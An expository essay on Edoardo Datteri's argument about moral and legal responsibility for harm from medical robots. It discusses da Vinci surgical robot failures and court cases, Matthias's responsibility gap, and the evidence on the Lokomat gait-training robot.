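# Edoardo Datteri on responsibility for harm caused by medical robots

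## What the article claims and the debate it entered

Medical robots assist surgeons, move the legs of patients who are relearning to walk, and help disabled and elderly people. They sometimes injure the people they are meant to help, and someone must then settle who is to blame and who pays. Before that, a hospital must decide whether to use the robot at all. Edoardo Datteri, an Italian philosopher of science, took up both questions in *Predicting the Long-Term Effects of Human-Robot Interaction*, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2013. He concludes that existing moral and legal ideas can deal with most of the injuries robots have already caused, and that much of the worry about deploying robots concerns ordinary engineering problems. For Datteri, the hard case is a robot that works as designed but may still harm the patient, because science cannot yet predict the treatment's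 long-term effects.

### Where the article came from

Datteri is professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Milano-Bicocca, where he directs the RobotiCSS laboratory. He mainly studies robots as scientific models, which researchers use to test ideas about how animals and people think and behave. Only a small part of his work concerns ethics, but the 2013 article depends on a question that recurs throughout his other work: how far does a scientific model of a living system allow researchers to predict what that system will do?

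The argument developed over some years. In *Ética y robótica*, Fabris, Bartolommei and Datteri (2008) rejected the idea that people can shift responsibility to their machines. They wrote that builders and programmers are directly responsible for what a machine does, and that its users are indirectly responsible because by using it they accept its rules of use. In the same year, Datteri and three co-authors published an article on bionic systems, which Datteri later cited for its similar concerns about what brain-machine interfaces do to the nervous system.

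Datteri and Tamburrini (2009), in *Ethical reflections on healthcare robotics*, surveyed robots for surgery, diagnosis, rehabilitation, prosthetics and personal assistance. They listed responsibility as one ethical problem among several, alongside bodily and mental integrity, autonomy and fair access to care. The same volume also contains *Robot ethics*, in which Guglielmo Tamburrini (2009), a philosopher of science in Naples, proposed approaching responsibility through the philosophy of science, by examining models of how robots learn and interact with their surroundings. Datteri's article follows this approach closely, and he thanks Tamburrini in the acknowledgments for discussions of the topic.

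In 2010 Datteri published an article in Italian titled "Danni senza anomalie" ("harm without anomalies") in the journal *Informatica e Diritto*. The title already describes the case that the 2013 article treats as new.

### The responsibility gap

By then, philosophers of technology were arguing over a different kind of case. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias claimed that machines that learn can create such a gap by causing harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

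Matthias's argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had other courses of action to choose from. This condition is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and so hands control to the operator. The operator is then responsible for harm that results when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

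Even in this traditional picture, some accidents are nobody's responsibility. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. Society bears such losses through taxes and insurance.

In another version of the case, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It photographs the terrain it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route, but it falls into a hole again. The two people who would normally answer for the machine now each have a good excuse. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle made the fatal choice using data it gathered after landing.

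Matthias argues that better inspection would not help much. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights, which engineers cannot read as rules and check one by one. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it keeps doing this after delivery, some errors are a necessary part of how it works. As programmers adopt these methods, they gradually lose control and come to resemble breeders of "software organisms" more than people who write code. Matthias also thinks that society will not give these machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same jobs. One of the examples is a medical program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist, where nobody is available to check its mistakes.

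The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from prediction to control. A manufacturer may be unable to predict what a particular lift will do on a given morning but still know quite well how often lifts of that type go wrong. Matthias considers this and dismisses it because a statistical fact is no guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but a person who knows the error rate still controls whether to sell or install the machine. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, which says that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible for having sold such lifts, though not for the particular failure. Datteri's article gives this earlier decision, whether to use the machine at all, its own heading.

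### Blame and compensation

The reply that Datteri cites came from Tamburrini and his colleagues. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) argued that a robot learns successfully only if certain background assumptions about its task and surroundings hold, and that these assumptions are conjectures. On that basis, they considered who should answer for damage these robots cause, and called for research into how to anticipate harmful errors. Two of the three had already answered Matthias directly in a shorter paper on the same theme.

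In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) accept Matthias's premise about prediction and even strengthen it. For some tasks, researchers can use one mathematical theory of learning to show that a program will very probably come close to the right answer. This limits how often the program errs, but not how much damage a rare error will do. Many methods in practical use lack even this guarantee. Engineers test the trained program on fresh examples, but the test is reliable only if those examples represent the cases the robot will meet. A program can also fit the accidents of its training data too closely. In one experiment they cite, with five tasks and noisy data, this fault lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 per cent on most problems.

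Marino and Tamburrini reject the condition of control, at least as a condition on every kind of responsibility. Matthias had mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but they separate the two. Blaming people means holding that they acted wrongly, and that does seem to require that they had some control over the outcome. But people can be made to pay for a loss without such control. Parents sometimes have to compensate for damage done by their children, owners for damage done by their pets, and factory owners for damage done by their workers, even where no clear causal chain leads back to them. Producers may have to pay on even weaker grounds, under the old maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which holds that whoever takes the benefits takes the burdens too. Courts have long applied such rules. Learning robots add new cases for these rules to cover, and Marino and Tamburrini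 conclude that there are "no responsibility gaps and no conceptual vacua" to face.

Marino and Tamburrini leave blame roughly where Matthias left it. They accept that nobody is blameworthy if nobody had control, and that such cases will occur, but they deny that justice then has nothing to offer the injured party. They disagree with Matthias about whether it is fair to make the manufacturer pay. Matthias, who extends the condition of control to legal liability, finds it unjust to charge a manufacturer for harm it could not have averted. Marino and Tamburrini think the manufacturer's expected profit is reason enough. They seem to have the better case on compensation, since the law has long worked this way and Matthias gives no separate argument against it. However, an injured patient who also wants some person to admit a wrong may still not get that admission.

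### Datteri's three claims

Datteri distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. *Retrospective responsibility* concerns who should be blamed or made to pay for a harm that has already happened. *Prospective responsibility* concerns whether it is ethically acceptable to deploy a given robot for a given task.

The second term can confuse readers because other authors use it differently. Some mean the duties that surgeons and makers have before any harm occurs. Marino and Tamburrini use it when asking who should help write the liability rules for learning robots. Datteri rules out that reading in his first endnote, where he separates the question of whether to deploy a robot from the question of who will be legally responsible if it causes harm. He allows that the two can be connected, since someone might argue that a certain robot is acceptable only if a certain liability rule is in force. For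 instance, a hospital could agree to a new device provided that its maker compensates every injured patient, whoever was at fault. Datteri doesn't pursue the connection further, but says that more analysis of it would help.

The article also makes a division by behaviour, which is independent of the division by time. A robot's behaviour is *anomalous* when it departs from the design, for instance because a bolt has come loose or the program contains an error. It is *normal* when it matches the design and the settings, whether or not it helps the patient.

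Datteri makes three claims. The first is that existing moral and legal concepts are enough to settle most retrospective problems, such as those raised by injuries in operations with the da Vinci surgical robot. The second is that many prospective problems are well-known engineering problems that roboticists deal with in their daily work, so they raise no particularly novel ethical issue. The third is that new and difficult prospective problems may arise when a robot's normal behaviour causes harm. His example is the Lokomat, a robot that trains patients to walk.

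| | Retrospective: who answers for a past harm? | Prospective: is it acceptable to deploy the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomalous behaviour** | Existing concepts settle most cases | Largely a matter of familiar engineering |
| **Normal behaviour** | Existing concepts cover careless or untrained use; harm that nobody could foresee is left open | **New:** the long-term effects on the patient may be unknown |

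The table links the engineering problems to anomalies, but this is an inference. In the abstract, Datteri does not make that link explicitly. He contrasts these problems with harm from normal behaviour, so the natural reading is that they concern robots that break down or go wrong. Engineers know how to study how often a joint fails and what the arm does when it fails. They can measure failure rates, add sensors and brakes, and test again.

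None of those remedies addresses the cell marked as new. If a robot moves a patient's legs exactly as programmed, more reliable hardware will deliver the same movements more reliably. The clinic lacks knowledge of how such movements affect a recovering nervous system over time, and robotics alone cannot supply it.

The lower left cell is harder to fill. Datteri discusses negligence and poor training, and ordinary ideas of fault cover a badly trained surgeon who injures a patient with a robot that works properly. But suppose that a competent therapist follows the instructions, the machine works flawlessly, and years later the patient walks worse than other treatment would have allowed. Nobody was careless, so blame looks out of place. Whether anybody owes compensation depends on whether the law holds makers liable for dangers that no one could have known about. A claimant would also have to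 show that the robot caused the harm. Datteri is confident about "most" retrospective problems, and in the endnotes he sets aside both the philosophy of causation and any deeper study of the criteria for moral and legal responsibility. This case looks like one of the exceptions. A responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described could open here even without a learning machine.

Datteri argues that uncertainty about a medical robot's long-term effects makes the decision to use it on a patient harder to justify, but that whoever makes the decision is still responsible for it. This is a much narrower thesis than the article's title can suggest, which is that nobody can predict how people and robots will affect each other and therefore nobody can be responsible for the results. It also differs from Matthias's view that unpredictability leaves nobody who could answer for a harm. Matthias's examples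 involve machines that behave unpredictably, whereas in Datteri's central example the machine's movements are under control and the uncertainty concerns the patient. Giving the robot the ability to learn would not remove this uncertainty. In an endnote, Datteri considers a gait trainer that learns to imitate the movements of human therapists, and answers that the result would still depend on assumptions about what good therapy is, much as Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini had said of learning robots in general.

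## Injuries in operations with the da Vinci robot

Datteri's main example of past harm is the da Vinci, a teleoperated surgical robot from the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, looks at a three-dimensional picture of the inside of the patient's body and moves two handpieces below the display. The robot's instruments simultaneously reproduce each movement of the surgeon's hands, wrists and fingers, and the system filters out natural tremor (Guerra, 2021, *Evolving artificial intelligence and robotics in medicine, evolving European law*). PSNet's *Robotic Surgery* describes a version in which one arm holds the camera and three hold instruments, while an assistant at the bedside changes the instruments and does manual jobs such as suction.

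The da Vinci robot makes no surgical decisions, but the surgeon may not be responsible for everything it does. Datteri points out in an endnote that teleoperated robots can behave anomalously too. A command passes through sensors, software, motors and joints before it reaches the tissue, and a fault in any of them can make the instrument move differently from the surgeon's hand. Datteri gives two examples of an anomaly, a loose bolt and a programming error, and both have happened. In a case published in 2010, which he cites, a bolt in a pair of forceps came loose during a prostate removal. The forceps worked less well, and the team then had trouble getting them out. *Device failures associated with patient injuries during robot-assisted laparoscopic surgeries* (Andonian, Okeke and colleagues, 2008) lists a patient who suffered a haematoma, a pocket of blood in the tissue, after a software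 error moved the camera in 2003.

### What the early studies counted

The studies that Datteri cites date from the robot's first decade. Borden, Kozlowski and colleagues (2007), in *Mechanical failure rate of da Vinci robotic system*, reviewed the first 350 robotic prostate removals scheduled at their Seattle hospital. Faults prevented the team from completing nine of them (2.6 per cent) with the robot. Staff found six of the faults before anaesthesia, and all six patients chose to reschedule. The other three faults, in the picture for one eye, a camera and a console handpiece, occurred during surgery. The surgeons completed one of these operations by ordinary keyhole surgery and two through an open incision. No patient suffered a complication from the failure itself.

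Andonian and colleagues searched the national database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices. By August 2007 it held 189 reports on surgical robots, 168 about the da Vinci and 21 about an earlier rival. The company estimated that surgeons had done 50,000 robotic operations, which gives a failure rate of 0.38 per cent. Only nine reports involved an injury, and in two of those, including the one death, no device had malfunctioned.

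The 0.38 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Andonian and colleagues warn that the database is unsuitable for calculating rates. At one point they also describe the 50,000 operations as urological only, although the reports include heart and gynaecological surgery. If the Seattle rate had held everywhere, 50,000 operations would have produced about 1,300 failures, roughly seven times the number of reports. But Andonian and colleagues also cite a survey of 6,426 prostate operations at several hospitals, which found critical failures in only 0.3 per cent, and a single hospital where the robot failed at set-up in 0.5 per cent of 725 operations. The failure rate probably varied a good deal between hospitals and versions of the machine.

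These studies do agree that a failure seldom hurt anyone, mainly because a surgeon could postpone the operation or finish it another way. Some failures were harder to deal with. *Failure of a robotic arm during da Vinci prostatectomy* (Koliakos, Denaeyer and Willemsen, 2008) describes a needle holder whose joint broke at such an angle that it would not come back out through its tube. The surgeons had to make a larger cut to remove it. They later found that a small piece had stayed in the patient's abdomen, where even an X-ray did not show it.

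### Injuries without a malfunction

The press accounts mostly concern surgeons who were new to the machine. The earliest that Datteri cites, a Florida newspaper article from October 2002, probably relates to a patient in Tampa who died after a robotic operation to remove a cancerous kidney. The family sued the hospital, arguing that supervisors had not made sure the surgeon was properly trained. According to *Lawsuit Targets Tampa, Fla., Doctor's Training*, the surgeon had attended the manufacturer's three-day seminar. The suit alleged that he removed the gallbladder from a dead body there but did not complete the practice operation, the removal of a pig's kidney. The case also raised a question of consent, which a medical newsletter used as its headline, *If you're inexperienced, should you tell patients?* (2004).

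In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on injuries at a small hospital in New Hampshire. Two patients had torn bladders, and one woman needed four more operations. According to *Officials Investigate If Use Of Surgical Robot Led To Injuries* (KFF Health News), the newspaper found no sign of a technical malfunction, and experienced users warned that the robot takes considerable practice. A US government summary of the article, Carreyrou (2010), *Surgical robot examined in injuries*, mentions that poor training and pressure to get through more work may have made the errors worse.

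These robots behaved normally in Datteri's sense, so the cases depend on whether the surgeon or the hospital was negligent. To judge that, we need to know how much practice is enough, which is not obvious. In an endnote, Datteri suggests that simulators may help surgeons reach a good standard in fewer hours, as flight simulators do for the operators of military drones. Da Vinci simulators are difficult to make because they have to reproduce the physical properties of the patient's organs as well as the robot's movements. Some were already on sale, but Datteri thought the research was in its infancy and said that its progress would matter for judgements of negligence. Good simulators will probably raise the standard of care, because once they are cheap and common, a surgeon who doesn't use them will have a poorer excuse. In 2013 the surgeon David Samadi told BioWorld, in *Should we be wary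 of surgical robots?*, that many hospitals' requirements for robotic surgery were insufficient, and called for enforced national standards.

### Later reports to the regulator

The number of reports grew quickly after the early studies. According to the National Center for Health Research's *New Concerns on Robotic Surgeries*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found thousands of mishaps reported between January 2000 and August 2012, including 174 injuries and 71 deaths. By then surgeons had used the robot in more than a million operations. Guerra puts the number of reports from 2000 to 2013 at more than 10,000, including more than 8,000 of malfunctions, more than 1,400 of injuries and more than 140 of deaths.

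One additional year of surgery can hardly explain the difference between 174 injuries and 1,400. The researchers may have searched the database differently, and many reports came in late. CMAJ (2013), the Canadian medical journal, counted 3,697 da Vinci reports in 2013 up to 3 November, against 1,595 in all of 2012, but it also published the explanation that such a rise may only mean the company had recently learned of older events. The FDA cannot make doctors report injuries. According to Lake Tahoe News, in *FDA questions unreported robot surgery injuries* (2014), hospitals are supposed to report them, but critics say they often don't, and a Bloomberg review found dozens that had gone unreported for years.

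A report to the regulator can show that a certain failure is possible and how it came about. It is poor evidence of how often the failure happens, because many harmful events are missing from the database and nobody knows how many. It is also poor evidence of what caused the harm. In *MAUDE analysis of robotic-assisted gynecologic surgery* (2014), doctors attributed 21 per cent of the injuries to the operator and 14 per cent to technical failure. The remaining 65 per cent had no direct connection with the use of the robot.

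More recent papers describe failures much like the early ones. In the 2024 paper *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, surgeons list 11 problems with instruments in chest operations and also link five of them to human factors. *Retention of a Detached Robotic Scissors Tip Cover in the Abdominal Wall*, a case report from January 2026, describes an operation for rectal cancer in which the cover of the scissors came off inside the patient. Neither the assistant who withdrew the instrument nor the nurse who took it noticed.

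### One burn and its possible causes

The da Vinci's scissors carry an electric current that cuts and seals tissue, and an insulating cover protects nearby tissue. *Iliac vein injury due to a damaged Hot Shears™ tip cover* (Lorenzo, Jeong and colleagues, 2011) reports a prostate operation in which two holes in the cover, each a millimetre wide, led to perforations in two pelvic veins. The surgeons stopped the bleeding. The case can be used to test how far existing ideas of responsibility reach, by supposing that such a patient had suffered lasting harm and sued in the United States.

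| What went wrong | Who is to blame | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The cover left the factory defective | The manufacturer's staff, if they knew or should have known | The manufacturer, usually even if nobody was careless |
| The hospital reused a worn cover or skipped an inspection | The staff who did so and any managers who allowed it | The hospital, or a contractor that did the maintenance badly |
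| The surgeon damaged the cover or used the current carelessly | The surgeon | The surgeon or the hospital, often through an insurer |
| The surgeon had too little training | The surgeon, and whoever approved the surgeon for the robot | The surgeon and the hospital, and possibly the manufacturer if its warnings were inadequate |

Each row has an answer, as Datteri's first claim predicts, and none of the answers requires a new idea of responsibility. But the same two categories fit every row. Andonian and colleagues thought that user error could account for a very similar case from 2007, in which a hole in a cover led to a torn vein, and also for a burn from a frayed cable. But a frayed cable might equally result from a manufacturing fault or a failure of maintenance, and the injured patient needs to know which.

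Responsibility can also change with what people know. Tobe's *A flurry of bad publicity for Intuitive Surgical* (2013) notes that in May 2013 the manufacturer told its customers that the scissors themselves could develop invisible cracks, leak current and burn patients. A nurse who misses an invisible crack has done nothing wrong. The manufacturer has a weaker defence once it knows about the cracks, though for earlier injuries some legal systems would let it argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

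### Proving the cause in court

A critic of Datteri could object that the law provides no remedy for such injuries or, more modestly, that it provides one but patients cannot prove their claims. The American cases support the more modest objection much more strongly.

In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit considered a prostate operation in which the robot displayed error messages and stopped working. Neither the surgical team nor a company representative could restart it, so the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. A week later the patient, Roland Mracek, was hospitalized with blood in his urine. He was left with erectile dysfunction and severe groin pain.

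To win damages for a defective product, Mracek had to show that the robot was defective, that the defect caused his injury, and that it existed when the robot left the manufacturer. He had no direct proof of a defect, so he relied on the *malfunction theory*, which allows a plaintiff to infer one from the circumstances after ruling out misuse and other reasonable causes. The judges ruled against him, finding no evidence from which a jury could conclude that the breakdown had caused his symptoms. His own urologist had recorded the erectile dysfunction without giving an opinion on its cause.

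For such questions, Datteri refers readers to the philosopher James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. In Mracek's case, the question is whether he would have been well if the robot had kept working. Prostate removal can damage the nerves with or without a robot, so the error messages were not enough to answer that question.

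Guerra describes a similar obstacle in *O'Brien v. Intuitive Surgical*, an Illinois case about an operation on the pancreas. The court reasoned that the robot only supports the surgeon, who has to carry on with ordinary instruments if it fails. The patient would therefore have had to allege and prove that he was injured directly by the malfunction or by the delay in switching instruments. Few failures hurt anyone because the surgeon can take over, but this also makes it harder for a patient to show that a failure caused an injury.

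According to Guerra, surgical robots record every command they receive during an operation, but neither the hospital nor the patient has direct access to the record. Guerra wants it to be available on request to the patient, the patient's lawyer and others able to analyse the incident. In a case like that of the scissors, the record would show what the surgeon did in the seconds before the burn, but not how the cover came to have holes. Guerra also discusses a proposal by Beglinger (2019) to relax the malfunction theory. The patient would only have to rule out abnormal or unreasonable use, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that something other than a defect caused the injury.

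In a later case about a pistol, the Third Circuit held that a plaintiff needs an expert on causation only if the jury would otherwise have to speculate, as the law firm Marshall Dennehey explains in *Third Circuit Court of Appeals Holds a Product Liability Plaintiff Does Not Need an Expert to Survive Summary Judgment in Certain Cases*. This rule might help a patient with a burn next to a cracked instrument. It probably would not have helped Mracek, because ordinary jurors cannot tell whether a stalled robot or the surgery itself caused nerve damage.

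Better access to records and a lighter burden of proof would change who wins lawsuits, but not the grounds of responsibility. Datteri's claim that existing concepts suffice is therefore compatible with the modest objection, unless it is taken to mean that injured patients usually get compensation. It is hard to establish how often they do, because most of the da Vinci cases were settled out of court.

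### The duty to warn the hospital

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) is the best test of the stronger objection, because the patient's remaining claim did not depend on any defect in the robot. The Washington Supreme Court considered a prostate removal from 2008. The surgeon had done between 80 and 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the da Vinci, both under supervision. Fred Taylor was his first patient with the robot without a supervisor. The company advised surgeons to start with simple cases, in patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon also did not follow the company's instruction to tilt him steeply head-down.

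During the operation the surgeon found a tear in the wall of the rectum and switched to open surgery. Taylor then suffered respiratory failure and infection, became incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

The surgeon, a partner, their practice and the hospital all settled before trial, leaving the manufacturer as the only defendant. The jury found that it had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. On appeal, Taylor's widow argued that the company should have warned the hospital as well. Experts had testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot, yet this hospital approved them after the two supervised operations that the company required. One other hospital in the state asked for three, and another for four.

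The company relied on an established rule that the maker of a medical product fulfils its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can judge what they need to know. The court replied that a doctor has no such role between the manufacturer and the hospital. Hospitals have their own duty to make sure their surgeons are competent, and they need to know a machine's dangers to decide who may use it. The court ordered a new trial and told the lower court to judge the warnings by strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for an inadequate warning even if it took reasonable care. It also allowed a jury to consider whether the surgeon's own negligence, despite such specific warnings, relieved the company of liability.

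Justice Madsen, dissenting, accepted that the company had a duty to warn the hospital but thought that only the hospital could sue over it. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017), a lawyer at a Seattle firm, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. Madsen's point has some force, because Taylor's widow had already settled with the hospital over its decision to approve the surgeon. But a warning to a hospital is meant to protect patients, and if only the hospital can enforce the duty, they depend on an institution that may itself be at fault.

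The judges called the question novel but answered it with a product liability statute from 1981 and a hospital's existing duty of care. This is good evidence for Datteri's view that the concepts were already available. Applying them still took time. The ruling came more than eight years after the operation, and sixteen years after the FDA had cleared the robot for removing prostates.

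## A rehabilitation robot that may harm while working as designed

In the da Vinci cases, either the machine had failed or somebody's training or judgement was in question. Datteri's other example, the Lokomat, might harm a patient even if it works properly and the staff make no mistakes. Made by the Swiss company Hocoma, it is a motorised exoskeleton that moves a patient's legs over a treadmill while a harness carries part of the body's weight. Most of its patients are relearning to walk after a stroke or a spinal cord injury.

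### How the Lokomat works

Before such machines existed, therapists moved the patient's legs by hand. Marchal-Crespo and Riener (2022), in *Technology of the Robotic Gait Orthosis Lokomat*, explain that sessions tend to be short because the work is so tiring, and that a patient with paralysed or very stiff legs may need more than two therapists. In 1995, a team at the Balgrist hospital in Zurich began developing a machine to do this work. By February 2020, clinics around the world had installed about 1,000 Lokomats.

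Straps attach the patient's waist, thighs and lower legs to the exoskeleton. Motors bend and straighten the hips and knees in a stored pattern of steps, which the therapist adjusts to the patient. In the first versions, the pelvis could only move up and down. A module introduced in 2014 lets the pelvis shift up to four centimetres to each side and turn up to four degrees.

In the earliest control mode, the motors keep the legs on the stored pattern whether or not the patient makes an effort. Later modes let the legs stray from the pattern and apply a corrective force that depends on how far they have strayed. The therapist's settings can also have effects that are easy to miss. Iosa, Morone and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Three Laws of Neurorobotics* that raising the Lokomat's speed makes each step quicker without making it longer. To lengthen the steps, the therapist has to widen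 the hip movement separately.

The machine's sensors monitor forces and positions, its software stops the motors if the legs depart too far from the stored pattern, and both patient and therapist can stop the machine by hand. These safeguards protect the patient from a faulty motor or a sudden spasm, but not from a stored pattern that is itself bad for the patient, because then the legs don't depart from the pattern.

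### The studies behind the worry

Hidler and Wall (2005), in *Alterations in muscle activation patterns during robotic-assisted walking*, compared the muscle activity of healthy people walking on an ordinary treadmill and in the Lokomat. They recorded 60 seconds of walking and divided the averaged stride into seven phases. In the Lokomat, the muscles at the front and back of the thigh were more active while the leg swung forward, and the muscles that move the ankle were less active during most of the stride. Hidler and Wall concluded that restricting the legs and pelvis changes natural muscle activity.

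The change is not necessarily bad for patients. In an endnote, Datteri quotes Hidler and Wall's remark that restricted movement often helps early in recovery, when patients are easily overwhelmed by the number of things they have to control. Later measurements on stroke patients who could already walk alone were also fairly reassuring, since their muscle activity in the Lokomat was more symmetrical and closer to that of healthy people on a treadmill.

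Two randomised trials tested whether patients recovered as well with the robot as without it. In *Enhanced gait-related improvements after therapist- versus robotic-assisted locomotor training*, Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008) studied 48 people who had had a stroke some time before and could walk. Each had twelve half-hour sessions on a treadmill, either in the Lokomat or with one therapist who helped only as much as necessary. Walking speed rose by an average of 0.13 metres per second with the therapist and 0.07 with the robot. Patients in the therapist's group also got better at standing on the weak leg.

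Hidler, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat*, studied 63 people who had had a stroke within the previous six months. After 24 one-hour sessions, walking speed had risen by 0.25 metres per second with conventional training and by 0.12 with the robot, and the difference was still there three months later. The trial was weakened because the assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and the researchers did not analyse all patients in their originally assigned groups.

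In both trials the patients who used the robot improved on average, so neither shows that it made people worse, only that patients gained less from it than from a therapist. A plausible explanation, from Marchal-Crespo and Riener, is that people learn movements better when they can vary them and make mistakes. Rigid guidance prevents both and may also lead patients to try less hard. In a study they cite, manual training that left room for variation improved coordination within the leg after a stroke, while Lokomat training in the rigid mode did not.

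### From incomplete theory to a doubt about deployment

A reconstruction of Datteri's argument has four steps:

1. A clinic may use a robot on patients only if it has good grounds to expect effects that compare acceptably with those of other available treatments.
2. The long-term effects of gait training depend on how the patient's nervous system reorganises in response to the movements.
3. The theory of this reorganisation is incomplete, and trials have not made up for the missing knowledge.
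4. A robot that works without fault may therefore deliver a poor or even harmful therapy, and better engineering alone cannot rule this out.

The third step requires both an incomplete theory and a lack of good trials, because an incomplete theory is not a serious problem on its own. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Datteri seems to have recognized this, since according to Iosa and colleagues he argued that neither experiments nor theory gave good support to the claim that Lokomat therapies are at least as beneficial as conventional ones.

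An endnote explains that researchers study this reorganisation by applying magnetic pulses to the scalp above the part of the brain that controls movement and recording which muscles respond. This lets them measure how large an area of the brain controls each muscle. Datteri cites some evidence that these areas grow and become more excitable as patients recover through active training. But this is a correlation, and a therapist can't tell from it which movements will produce the growth. Several years after Datteri's article, Cajigas, Koenig and colleagues (2017) wrote in a study of the Lokomat that limited understanding of how the nervous system adapts still makes it difficult to predict how patients will respond to gait robots.

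Even good trials would leave some need for theory. A trial measures the average result of certain settings in certain patients over a certain period. But a therapist can program the Lokomat to deliver a therapy that nobody has tested, and needs some theory to guide that choice.

In another endnote, Datteri says that his worry concerns Lokomat-based therapies, not the Lokomat itself. He considers the machine state-of-the-art and flexible, apart from structural limits such as the restricted pelvis. The problem is how to program it so that patients do at least as well as with a human therapist. He also refers to work that uses the Lokomat to study recovery, so the robot might help supply the missing theory.

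Hocoma's later pelvis module and the gentler control modes address the two main complaints in the early studies. Engineers built them, but the reasons for building them came from research on walking and learning. It remains uncertain whether patients should aim for natural-looking steps. Iosa and colleagues doubt that this is the right aim for severely affected patients, who may never recover a normal gait and mainly need to walk on their own.

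### Learning from therapists

If nobody can write down what good therapy is, a robot might still learn it by copying skilled therapists. Datteri imagines a therapist moving the exoskeleton together with the patient's legs, while a learning program, possibly a neural network, would try to extract the pattern of joint movements and reproduce it later. He replies that this would not remove the need for theory, because the program would still rely on assumptions about good therapy.

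Suppose, for example, that a therapist guides a patient through 500 steps, all slightly different. The program's designers have to decide which therapists to copy, whether to record the positions of the joints or the forces on them, and whether the differences between steps are noise or skilled responses to the patient. They cannot answer these questions from the recordings, because many different rules would fit the same 500 steps but give different results for the next patient.

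Engineers have since built something close to what Datteri imagined. They trained a neural network on sessions with eight stroke patients to predict, from the patient's movements, the forces a therapist would apply at the joints, and then connected it to an exoskeleton. An exoskeleton controlled this way can match the therapist closely and still deliver poor therapy if the therapist's method is poor. To know whether the therapy works, researchers would have to measure how well patients walk afterwards. Datteri's point is compatible with the fact that copying therapists may well give a better starting point than a fixed pattern of steps.

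### Injury, lack of benefit and lost benefit

"Harm" here covers three outcomes. Training may injure the patient, fail to help, or help less than another treatment would have in the same hours. Iosa and colleagues count all three as damage, because the patient could have spent the time with a less effective robot on something better.

Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, looked for injuries in 50 studies of gait robots with 985 participants. Of the 489 people who trained in the Lokomat, between 12 and 18 per cent had an adverse event, mostly damaged or sore skin and pain in muscles or joints. Three events were severe: an open skin wound, a tendon disorder and a broken shin bone. The percentages are rough because Bessler and colleagues left out studies that did not mention adverse events and included some case reports written to describe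 an injury.

The broken bone is a good example of harm without an anomaly. The patient, whose legs were partly paralysed, had completed 18 half-hour sessions and complained of knee pain at the start of the nineteenth. The doctors reported no unusual event. A later scan showed low bone density, but not low enough to have ruled out Lokomat training.

However, a broken bone can be explained without a gap in neuroscience. Bessler and colleagues think that injuries to bones and joints probably occur when the robot's joints are out of line with the patient's, which puts extra force on the leg. Engineers can measure such forces and design against them, although nobody has yet defined safe limits for continuous contact. So some harm from normal behaviour is a familiar engineering problem. Datteri's new difficulty is limited to slow effects on the nervous system, which would not show up in a log of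 events during training.

There is now much more evidence on whether the training helps. Mehrholz, Kugler and colleagues (2025) combined 101 trials with 4,224 participants in *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke*, an updated review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Patients who trained with a gait machine as well as having physiotherapy had higher odds of walking independently at the end of treatment (odds ratio 1.65, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.25), or about one more independent walker for every nine people treated. Average speed rose by only 0.05 metres per second and the distance walked in six minutes by 11 metres, which the reviewers do not count as real improvements.

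There is much less evidence on whether the benefit lasts. Only eight trials, with 569 participants, measured independence again some time after treatment. The odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.64, but the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 3.48. The benefit may last, but these trials are too few and too varied to show it. According to Cochrane's *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better*, training lasted three to four weeks in most of the 101 trials and never more than eight weeks, and many of the trials were small and of low quality.

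The review also pools the Lokomat with simpler machines, and results for the Lokomat alone are mixed. *The effect of the Lokomat® robotic-orthosis system on lower extremity rehabilitation* (2023) combined five studies with 164 patients and found no significant difference from conventional therapy in leg function. *Lokomat vs. Conventional Therapy* (2025), a small Slovak study, also found no significant difference in motor function. But in *Robotic versus Conventional Overground Gait Training in Subacute Stroke Survivors* (2023), a trial at several hospitals, patients who trained with a Lokomat or another gait robot gained twice as much walking speed as the control group.

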